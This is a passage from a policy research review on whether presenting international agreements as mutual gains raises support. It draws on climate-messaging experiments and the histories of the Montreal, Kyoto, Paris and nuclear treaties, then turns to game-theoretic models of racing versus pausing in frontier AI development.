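Even when loss aversion correctly predicts that a government will refuse to halt, the refusal may have a simpler explanation. The government may have concluded that its rival would cheat, in which case it would refuse whether or not it was loss-averse. *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (O'Neill, 2001) raises the more basic objection that attitudes to risk have a clear meaning only when outcomes have a natural measure, such as money. The calculation in which a concession of 10 feels like −17.1 assumes that someone can count units of whatever the state is giving up, which is possible for computing power but not for national security.

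The evidence from politicians suggests that framing affects leaders, but these objections make it unsafe to assume that an effect measured in students trading oranges would be the same size in treaty negotiations. Leaders must also consider how a deal will look at home. A historical study of nine occasions when the Soviet Union tried to reassure the United States found support for the theory that American policymakers' domestic political vulnerability affected whether they believed the signals. If that theory is right, a leader who fears looking weak may reject a deal that her own negotiators regard as a gain.

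## Do voters support treaties more when told what they gain?

Telling voters what they gain has usually raised support by a few percentage points or not at all, though most of the evidence comes from climate policy. The terms of an agreement, especially its cost, seem to matter more. Arguments against a treaty can also sway many voters.

### Jobs, health and community

Advocates of cutting greenhouse gas emissions usually argue that the cuts would prevent climate damage, which is a loss-avoidance frame. They could instead stress other benefits the same policies might bring, called co-benefits, such as new industries or cleaner air.

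For *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2015), Bain, Milfont and colleagues asked 6,196 people in 24 countries, mostly students, to imagine their society after it had acted on climate change. Participants said what would get better or worse, and how willing they were to take political action or save energy at home. They also decided how much of a possible $150 prize to give to an environmental group.

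People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring and moral society, were more willing to act. These expectations predicted willingness about as well as believing that climate change is important did. This also held among the 908 participants who doubted that climate change was real. Expectations about pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, were the weakest predictors overall.

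*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested whether messages about benefits work, as the results above suggest they should. In two experiments, 1,664 Americans were randomly assigned to read a justification of climate policy based on climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. None of the alternatives consistently did better than the usual argument about risk on questions about support for policies, personal behaviour or political engagement. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some estimates suggested that the new arguments reduced support for policies, though chance could explain this.

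The two findings are compatible. Bain and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, and they acknowledge that their correlations can't establish causation. People may expect climate action to bring prosperity because they already want such action. Even if the belief does increase support, a short text may not be enough to convince people of it.

Bernauer and McGrath deliberately kept much of the wording of a 2012 experiment by Bain and others but couldn't reproduce its results. However, they compared the new arguments with the usual one rather than with no argument. Their results therefore suggest that a mutual-gain frame does no better than a loss-avoidance frame, but don't show how either compares with a sacrifice frame.

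### A loss or a smaller gain

Hurlstone, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Framing and Normative Messages in Building Support*, came closer to testing the effect of describing a policy as a sacrifice. Official modelling implied that if Australia cut its emissions, incomes in 2020 would be lower than without the cuts but still higher than at the time of the study. Some participants saw a chart that presented the cost as a fall from the income expected for 2020. Others saw a chart that presented it as a smaller rise from the average income at the time, $50,400. All participants then chose how much Australia should cut its emissions, from 0% to 50%.

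A sample of 120 psychology students chose an average cut of 26%. Those who saw the smaller gain chose larger cuts than those who saw the loss, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,200 Australians whose ages and sexes matched the census. This group chose an average cut of 9%, and the gap between the charts shrank to about 0.15 standard deviations.

The costs were identical, but the loss chart showed only the cost, as a single bar, while the other chart showed current income and future income with and without the cuts. According to earlier research that Hurlstone and colleagues cite, between a fifth and a quarter of Australians wrongly believed that reducing emissions would push incomes below their current level. The income chart would have corrected this mistake, so some of its effect may have come from the facts rather than the framing. If the economy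 would keep growing during a halt on AI training, a minister could similarly point that out.

Half of the larger sample also saw how many people in the student study had chosen each level of cuts, but were told only that these people were other Australians. This information led people with the loss chart to choose larger cuts, which closed the gap between the two charts. Knowing what other citizens wanted increased the chosen cuts about as much as the more favourable description did, and combining the two added little. In the student study, by contrast, people who learned that Australia's electricity was among the most carbon-intensive in the world chose no larger cuts than those who didn't.

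### The terms of an agreement

Researchers can estimate how much voters care about a treaty's terms with a conjoint experiment, a method that psychologists and marketing researchers developed to study choices between products with several features. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012; revised version published 2013) applies this method to climate agreements and covers 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

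Each person saw four pairs of imaginary agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements varied in six features: the cost to an average household, how countries would divide the costs, how many countries would take part, what share of world emissions those countries produced, who would check compliance, and the penalty for missing a target. A computer picked the value of each feature at random. The features could combine into 2,880 different agreements, but the method doesn't require people to see them all.

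For example, the researchers measured the effect of participation by comparing how often people chose agreements with 20 countries and agreements with 80. The computer set every other feature at random, so the two sets had similar costs, penalties and inspectors on average. Any reliable difference in how often people chose them must come from the number of countries.

| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
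|---|---|
| Household costs equal to 1% of national income instead of 0.5% | −10 points |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Costs follow current emissions instead of falling only on rich countries | +5 to +7 points |
| Medium penalty instead of none | −2 points |
| High penalty instead of none | −5 points |

Cost mattered most, and support fell roughly in proportion as it rose. Low penalties made agreements slightly more popular, as did checks by an independent commission instead of national governments. If the effects add up, bringing in 60 more countries would almost offset raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of national income. According to Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, better terms turned majority opposition to an agreement into majority support in three of the four countries,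 and raised support in the United States from 29% to 47%.

These effects look larger than those of wording, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. In a forced choice, people must pick one agreement even if they dislike both, and seeing two prices side by side makes the difference obvious. In most message experiments, each person sees only one version.

The size of an effect also depends on which values the researchers show. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports a similar experiment on global vaccination, in which raising the cost per household from $1 to $20 reduced an agreement's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. Americans in the climate experiment reacted less strongly to an extra $50 or so every month. People probably judge a cost partly by comparing it with the other costs they are shown, so a conjoint experiment is better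 at ranking the terms of one agreement than at predicting a vote.

Even so, the evidence favours improving a treaty's terms before working on how to describe it to voters. A government that finds a cheaper way to comply, or persuades more countries to join, can also truthfully tell voters about that improvement. Researchers would need to vary both wording and terms in a single survey to compare their effects on support on the same scale.

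### Matching other countries

Voters might like broad agreements because they insist that other countries do their share, or because they think an agreement with more members will achieve more. Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both. Raising the number of countries from 20 to 160 increased support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation, but by only 9 among those who did not. The number of countries also mattered almost twice as much to people who had behaved as conditional cooperators in a small game about sharing gift cards as to others.

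When pollsters ask directly, few people say their country's effort should depend on what other countries do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed a survey of the United States and 12 European countries in which 79% wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 mostly developing countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, and 8% wanted it to act only if they did.

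Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries used more or less fossil fuel. They scored the answers from −100 for a large increase in American use to 100 for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and over 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more, because some people wanted the United States to burn more too, but about as many wanted it to cut its use to compensate. Just over half gave the same answer whatever other countries did, and 23% consistently wanted the United States to match them.

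That is a much smaller share of conditional cooperators than Gächter, Kölle and Quercia found among students who gave to a common pot. Players of that game lose money if they cooperate alone, while poll respondents lose nothing by saying their country should act alone. But people in the World Bank poll who expected action to raise energy prices were at least as likely as other respondents to favour it unconditionally, so not knowing the cost can't fully explain the difference.

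Voters tolerate costs somewhat more when other countries share them. In an experiment summarised by the German research cluster ECONtribute, support for a domestic carbon price fell by 7 points when the cost to households rose (in Germany, from €39 to €77 a month) while other countries kept their prices low. It fell by about 5 points when other industrialised countries also imposed high costs.

If voters thought about AI in the same way, they would welcome news that a rival had halted training, but would not necessarily demand that their own country resume it if the rival cheated. Tingley and Tomz found more support for economic sanctions and public shaming, especially against countries that were breaking a treaty. Respondents in the conjoint experiment disliked heavy penalties, but that survey set penalties in proportion to household costs, so people may have pictured paying the penalty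 themselves.

Voters may react differently to cheating on an AI agreement than to cheating on a climate agreement, though, because secretly training a more powerful AI model might enable a country to threaten its neighbours, and burning more coal does not.

### Arguments against a nuclear ban

Arms treaties raise this fear of a rival's advantage more directly. The US government has tried to discredit the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons since its adoption in 2017. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested the effect of such criticism on 1,219 Americans. Some read one of three government arguments against joining, and others read about opposition to the treaty within a social group.

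Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis on the same data and found no serious errors. The argument that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification reduced support for joining by 19 points, and the argument that the United States would give up weapons it needed for protection against other nuclear powers reduced it by 17. The claim that the ban would undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty and the message about a social group each had about half as much effect, which is close to what chance could produce.

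The argument about protection is similar to a sacrifice frame, and it also encourages people to compare their country with its rivals. But criticism of the treaty's enforcement reduced support at least as much, and a government can answer that criticism by negotiating better inspections. The messages barely changed people's general opposition to nuclear weapons, so voters can support a treaty's goal and still turn against the treaty.

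These effects are far larger than those of most positive messages about climate policy, but the experiment tested no arguments for the ban, so it can't show that criticism is more persuasive than praise. Without any message, about 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, which left more room for support to fall than to rise. People may also have deferred to their government regardless of the reason it gave.

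The argument about protection lowered support by 28 points among women and 8 points among men. Herzog and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they said in their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that the result surprised them. They had surveyed people in August 2019, and they also wondered whether the messages would have the same effects after Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine.

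Neither this experiment nor the climate ones asked people to choose between a deal that benefits two countries equally and one that leaves their own country ahead. The closest evidence comes from Bechtel and Scheve's survey, where people preferred sharing costs in proportion to emissions, which suggests that voters care about fairness. The survey varied household costs separately, so people weren't just choosing the lowest bill. But all the respondents lived in rich countries, and they may have resented paying while poorer countries paid nothing. A negotiator can't infer from this how voters would judge an AI deal with a military rival.

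### Larger tests and competing messages

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated earlier work on three highly cited messaging strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several of the attitudes the researchers had planned to measure, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

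The effects were also similar for supporters of different parties, which is some evidence against the popular advice that campaigners should choose frames to suit each audience's values. McCright and colleagues (2016) quote this advice from earlier writers.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, which tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective approach raised public, political or financial climate advocacy by up to 10 points. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), it told people that collective action had worked before and could work again, and that taking part could make them feel good.

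This is the best evidence in favour of a positive message, but it doesn't test a mutual-gain frame for a treaty. The message promised a personal reward and also gave people a reason to expect success, so either part could have caused the effect. The estimated effect is also likely to be somewhat too high, because it was the highest of 17 and which approach ranks first depends partly on luck.

Earlier experiments on political framing suggest that it has a larger effect on opinions. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 of them and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that many experiments that find no effect go unpublished, which could inflate the pooled effects on attitudes. Voelkel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a registered report, in which a journal accepts a study before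 anyone knows the results.

Gain and loss messages are often about equally persuasive, and one reason may be that they work through different emotions. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect* pooled 25 results from 5,772 people. Gain messages produced somewhat more positive emotion and loss messages somewhat more negative emotion, and each kind of emotion made the matching message more persuasive.

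In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman gave some people a single frame and others several, either all on one side of an issue or on both sides. In notes on the paper at adambrown.info, one reader concludes that experiments with only one frame exaggerate how much framing matters, because most contentious issues have strong frames on each side. If so, a mutual-gain message would lose some of its effect once opponents began to talk about sacrifice or the risk of cheating.

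Choosing a trusted messenger may not help much. *How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2019) tested arguments for and against a climate agreement and a trade deal between the European Union and the United States. People's trust in the group making an argument made little difference to how much the argument changed their opinions. Americans did care who had proposed the Cold War disarmament plan, but a Soviet leader is a very different messenger from a domestic company or campaign group.

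The experiments on Australian incomes and on the nuclear ban can't show whether the effects would last until a vote on ratification, because people gave their opinions in the same survey that contained the message. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that their messages failed because Americans had already heard so many claims about climate policy. If they are right, the messages people hear in everyday life have a lasting effect on their opinions, and a single paragraph in a survey is a poor test of what a long campaign would do.

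Some researchers expect messages to have larger effects on people who know little about an issue or have weak opinions about it. The nuclear ban treaty was only two years old when Herzog and colleagues ran their survey, which may help explain why their messages worked so well. Voters may be just as easy to sway, in either direction, when a government first announces an agreement on AI.

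## Did the presentation of past treaties affect who joined and what they did?

Governments seem to have joined treaties, and kept to them, mainly because of what they stood to gain or lose from the terms. It is hard to find a case where the way a treaty was described changed what governments did. Survey experiments on climate policy measure support, whereas past treaties also show who signed, how much they promised and whether they complied. But nobody assigned the treaty descriptions at random, and in the best-known cases the payoffs changed along with the descriptions.

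### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974, two scientists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful sunlight. The American debate centred on skin cancer, so the main argument for a treaty used a loss-avoidance frame. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) thinks it helped that people could easily picture the harm. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, though he adds that giving up spray cans required very little sacrifice.

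Similar warnings had much less effect in Europe. In 1985, when American officials warned that the ozone layer might suddenly collapse, European leaders accused them of scaremongering. Britain earned a lot of foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had great influence on the British government. American companies had less to lose, because the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. This suggests that costs mattered more than the warning, but European governments also doubted the science, and that alone may explain why they rejected the warning.

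Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how strict controls should be. According to a senior participant, the breakthrough came when the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached a similar conclusion.

| EPA estimate | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries join the protocol |
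|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still needed other countries to act, because cutting CFCs alone would barely have reduced ozone loss by 2100. The estimates depend on the value of lives saved as late as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good.

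The economic study is the best evidence from Montreal that telling a government what it stands to gain can change its position. But the study gave officials new information, so its influence wasn't strictly a framing effect.

The industry's interests were changing too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed an international freeze in 1986, after American companies had made progress on safe substitutes. Its reasons remain unclear, but a treaty would create a worldwide market for those substitutes. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw the same opportunity, and by 1990 the European Community wanted to eliminate CFCs.

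The economist Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its terms. Members may not trade in CFCs with countries that stay out. When Barrett wrote, members had never had to impose this ban, because the threat was enough. Poorer countries got easier limits at first, and a 1990 amendment set up a fund through which rich countries pay poorer ones' costs of complying. By July 2007, rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it.

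By the time of Sunstein's article, 183 countries had ratified the protocol and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. The treaty didn't cause the whole fall, since many countries had made cuts before it took effect, and larger cuts than it required. Sunstein doubts that they would all have done so without the negotiations, which spread information about the danger and the substitutes.

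### Kyoto's burdens and benefits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, meant to bring their total about 5% below its 1990 level by 2008–12. Its critics treated it as an unfair sacrifice, but President Clinton had presented the coming treaty as a gain. In a speech that October, published as The White House's *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change* (1997), he said that protecting the climate properly would bring "not sacrifice, but a higher standard of living". He also promised new businesses, new jobs and lower energy bills.

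Three months earlier, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 to ask Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set no limits for developing countries over the same period. Ten years before, it had voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone. The oil industry's press was also arguing about costs in August, when Oil & Gas Journal's *A climate change sales job* (1997) accused Clinton of running a "propaganda campaign" that put economic growth at risk.

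Clinton's October speech came after the senators had voted, so it couldn't have changed their vote, and he never asked them to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The case therefore shows only that a president presenting the treaty as a gain wasn't enough to get it ratified. His presentation may still have influenced some people.

It was also unclear whether the gain was real. An early Clinton administration analysis put the cost at $70 to $110 a year for an average family, while an industry-funded study put it at $2,700. An influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the most likely total cost at $325 billion for the United States and $217 billion for the world. The world figure was lower because Russia and other countries would make money by selling emission permits they didn't need.

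According to *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998), the total benefits to all countries exceed the total costs, provided that countries make the cuts as cheaply as possible. Even if that was right, a treaty that produces an overall gain can leave one of its most important members worse off. Calling it a mutual gain would then be wrong, and a senator who rejected that description wouldn't have been misled by how the treaty was presented.

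Many of the countries that joined gave up little. Developing countries had no limits. Russia agreed not to exceed its 1990 level of emissions, but its economic troubles had already reduced them by 30%. Germany accepted an 8% cut when the collapse of East German industry had already brought its emissions 10% below their 1990 level. The European Union (EU) later divided its joint target among its members, which is why Germany has a stricter limit in the table below.

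| Country | Kyoto limit, relative to base year (usually 1990) | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% |
| Germany | −21% | −18.4% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| Austria | −13% | +18.0% |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% |

These figures, which Barrett reports, leave out forestry and other land use and predate the years when the limits applied, but Canada's government had already given up on its target. A country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to join, so the penalty had no force.

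### From Kyoto to Paris

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, and China and India, which had no limits under Kyoto, made pledges too. Supporters talked a great deal about the economic opportunities of clean energy, but Clinton had done the same in 1997. The more obvious change was that governments could now choose their own targets and would face no penalty for missing them. Clean energy had also become much cheaper. Since all of this changed at once, the rise in participation is not evidence that talk of opportunity works.

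Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement fall far short of what its goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that, in the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if every country kept them. Keeping the overshoot of the 1.5°C warming limit as small as is still possible would take a 45% cut. Emissions have grown more slowly since Paris, averaging 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% from 1990 to 2015, but it's hard to tell how much of the slowdown is due to the agreement.

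Comparing the warming expected if governments keep their pledges with the warming expected under current policies gives a rough measure of how deep the pledges are. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. UNEP estimates 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), and 2.6°C under the pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

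The pledges would therefore reduce warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C more than governments' current policies. That difference probably understates what Paris achieved, because some governments may have adopted those policies as a result of the agreement. Broad participation can also be temporary. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, and Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing its targets adds 0.06 to 0.07°C to the warming expected if countries also meet their long-term pledges.

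### The nuclear bargain

The terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) include gains for states without nuclear weapons. These states promised not to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. A government could cite the relevant article when telling its parliament what the country would gain by joining.

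Almost every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The threat of a shared disaster may have mattered as much as the promise of peaceful nuclear technology. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that states accepted unprecedented inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war, and quotes President Kennedy's warning to the UN that war could put an end to mankind.

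This is weak evidence about the states that had to accept inspections, because the treaty would let Kennedy's country keep its weapons. Those states had another reason to want inspections, which was to find out whether their neighbours were building a bomb.

Many non-nuclear states complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) calls this a "disarmament deficit". Frustration over disarmament also helped bring about the nuclear ban treaty. NPT members remain divided over peaceful uses as well as over disarmament and the spread of weapons, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

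In May 2026, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, who had warned that the treaty might lose its credibility if the conference failed again.

Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue, so broken promises alone don't explain the failures. In 2026 the issue was Iran. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

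Still, the dispute was partly about the original bargain, because each side could claim that the other had failed to do its part. Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked facilities under international inspection. Many others wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

Although trust has been damaged, members have continued to express general support for the treaty, and few have tried to leave. But when a treaty promises a benefit in writing, members have something definite to complain about if they don't receive it. An AI agreement that promised countries access to advanced AI services in return for not developing their own would run the same risk.

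### When the words follow the payoffs

Governments are more likely to describe a treaty as a mutual gain if it is one. Imagine 100 treaties, half of which would leave every member better off. Governments describe 40 of these 50 as mutual gains, but only 10 of the other 50. Suppose also that wording has no effect, and that 90% of the treaties that benefit every member attract a broad membership, compared with 30% of the others. Then 39 of the 50 treaties described as mutual gains (78%) would attract a broad membership, compared with 21 of the remaining 50 (42%). A historian who compared the two groups would find a gap of 36 percentage points that was not caused by the wording.

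Historians can't solve this problem just by measuring the payoffs, because people disagree about them. Responding to the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that comparing Montreal with Kyoto plays down important differences between ozone depletion and climate change. The second objection is a good reason not to treat the treaties as a natural experiment. CFCs came from a few products and a fairly small number of companies, while greenhouse gases come from most of the world's energy use.

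A better test would compare governments that presented the same treaty differently to their legislatures. The 15 countries that belonged to the EU when it ratified Kyoto are hard to compare because their limits ranged from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% rise for Portugal. Even similar limits could require very different efforts. Austria and the United Kingdom had almost the same target, yet by 2005 Austria's emissions had risen by 18% and the United Kingdom's had fallen by about 15%. All 15 countries ratified the treaty, so a historian would also have to compare the size of the majorities, the conditions that legislators demanded or the laws they passed afterwards.

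Researchers could also follow one government over time. If its message changed while the terms and expected costs stayed the same, any change in support would be easier to attribute to the message. Private records, such as minutes from the Reagan administration, might also show whether officials changed their minds after seeing the economic study or had already decided and used it to justify their choice. Neither method is as good as random assignment, since a government may change its message because it sees opinion shifting.

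### How many join and how much they promise

Barrett argues that a climate treaty needs broad participation, good compliance and deep cuts, and that trying to improve one often weakens another. Almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention that preceded Kyoto, and all of them complied, but the convention didn't require them to cut emissions. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan would ratify it only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. The credits kept them in the treaty but reduced its effect.

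If a treaty covers 95% of the world's emissions and makes its members cut 2% more than they otherwise would, global emissions fall by 1.9%. A second treaty that covers 40% of emissions and requires a 10% cut would reduce the total by 4%. If a quarter of that reduction is lost because factories move to countries outside the treaty, the total falls by 3%. If members also make only half the cuts they promised, it falls by 1.5%, which is less than under the broader but shallower first treaty. Neither the number of signatories nor the size of the promised cuts would show which treaty reduced emissions more.

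A government can make a treaty sound painless by asking little of its members. If a mutual-gain frame comes with weaker terms, more countries may sign while each does less. The voters who preferred climate agreements with more members might also be satisfied with a long list of signatories and not notice how little each had promised.

Montreal largely avoided this trade-off because its terms changed what countries stood to gain. Staying out meant losing trade, the fund covered poorer members' costs, and the limits became stricter as substitutes improved. Barrett doubts that trade penalties would work as well for the climate, since officials would have to estimate the emissions behind many products, and countries that thought the penalties unfair might retaliate. Harsh penalties are also less credible if they hurt the countries that impose them.

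Finke assumes that penalties for breaking an AI agreement would be minor and that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Kyoto's members also had reputations to protect, but Canada still gave up on its target. A state that secretly broke an AI agreement would probably alarm its rivals more than Canada's emissions alarmed other countries, but it might also have much more to gain.

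## Would limits on frontier AI leave every party better off?

Presenting limits on frontier AI as mutual gains is accurate only if the gains exist. The limits would probably benefit rival states if racing carries a substantial risk of catastrophe and the limits last long enough to reduce it. But even when an agreement makes both states better off, each can still be tempted to break it, and better wording won't remove that temptation.

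### The risk at which racing stops paying

Suppose two states each get 50 if both restrain their AI development. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 80 and its rival gets 20, while if both race, each gets 50 on average. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and is equally likely whether one state races or both do. The table shows the expected payoffs for two levels of believed risk.

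| Choices | If racing carries a 10% risk | If racing carries a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | 72 for the racer, 18 for its rival | 40 for the racer, 10 for its rival |
| Both race | 45 each | 25 each |

If *p* is the believed risk, racing alone yields 80 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 50 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 37.5%. The states face a prisoner's dilemma below that level and a stag hunt above it, where each does best to restrain if the other does. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, because the 50 × (1 − *p*) from racing too is always more than the 20 × (1 − *p*) from restraining alone.

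At a 10% risk, a minister can truthfully say that joint restraint has a higher payoff than a race, 50 compared with 45. Her listeners could believe her and still want their country to race, because its payoff would be 72 if the rival held back. Inspections, penalties, or new evidence that the risk is higher than they thought could change their minds.

At a 50% risk, neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, so the remaining obstacle is each state's doubt that the other will keep it. Each state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 90% if the risk is 40%, and falls to 40% if the risk is 60%. A joint public statement could help if it changes what each state expects of the other, as the name of a game seems to change what players expect of each other.

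The 37.5% threshold depends on the payoffs. Winning alone is worth 30 more than joint restraint and a catastrophe is worth 50 less, so the threshold is 30 ÷ (30 + 50). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses similar reasoning to argue that the threshold could be much lower. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is only 10%. One commenter objected that leaders who expect advanced AI to extend their own lives might value winning much more highly.

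It isn't clear which side of the threshold governments are on. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the risk from an uncontrolled race would be higher, because the researchers' estimates allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate.

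*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is self-defeating. That case assumes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overpower any army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it, and a rival that expected it to be built might attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly warns that a country that joins the race could lose it, start a war or lose control of its AI.

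These dangers don't always make restraint rational for a state acting alone. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse their decision.

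A model from the research organisation RAND has a similar dividing line. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AI that can replace people at most mental work, so cooperation means taking precautions, not stopping. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, and that rushing raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80% if the other takes care. Rushing then gains that country 18 on average. If the added danger from rushing outweighs that gain for each country, neither has a reason to rush while the other takes care.

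Firms could also benefit from limits they wouldn't adopt alone. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race when their market is above a critical size, even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value.

### What a second year adds

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this model, using powerful AI and training stronger AI are both dangerous, but safety research reduces both dangers and continues during a pause. In the main version, the danger ends for both countries once either develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the alternative version, the other country keeps developing AI until it reaches that level too.

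| Scenario | Risk of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk of catastrophe if both countries carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the main version, the leader gets nearly all the benefit of a one-year joint pause by stopping alone. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower has less to learn as it catches up, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. If the leader stays paused after that, it loses its lead. A joint pause can continue without that loss, and the risk falls from 27% to 7% in the second year. A minister could therefore say that an agreement lets the leading country pause for longer without falling behind than it could alone.

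The 79% figure shows how much depends on what happens when one country finishes. Gan suggests that the winner might use its AI in a "defensive intervention" that ends the danger from the other country, but the model assumes this, with no account of how it would work. If that assumption is wrong, a two-year pause still helps, but catastrophe remains likely.

All these figures come from a model and are not forecasts. Gan takes several inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% risk of catastrophe for a country that develops AI at full speed. If that risk is set at 25% instead, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk, so an agreement can reduce the danger by much less.

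### Paying to catch cheats

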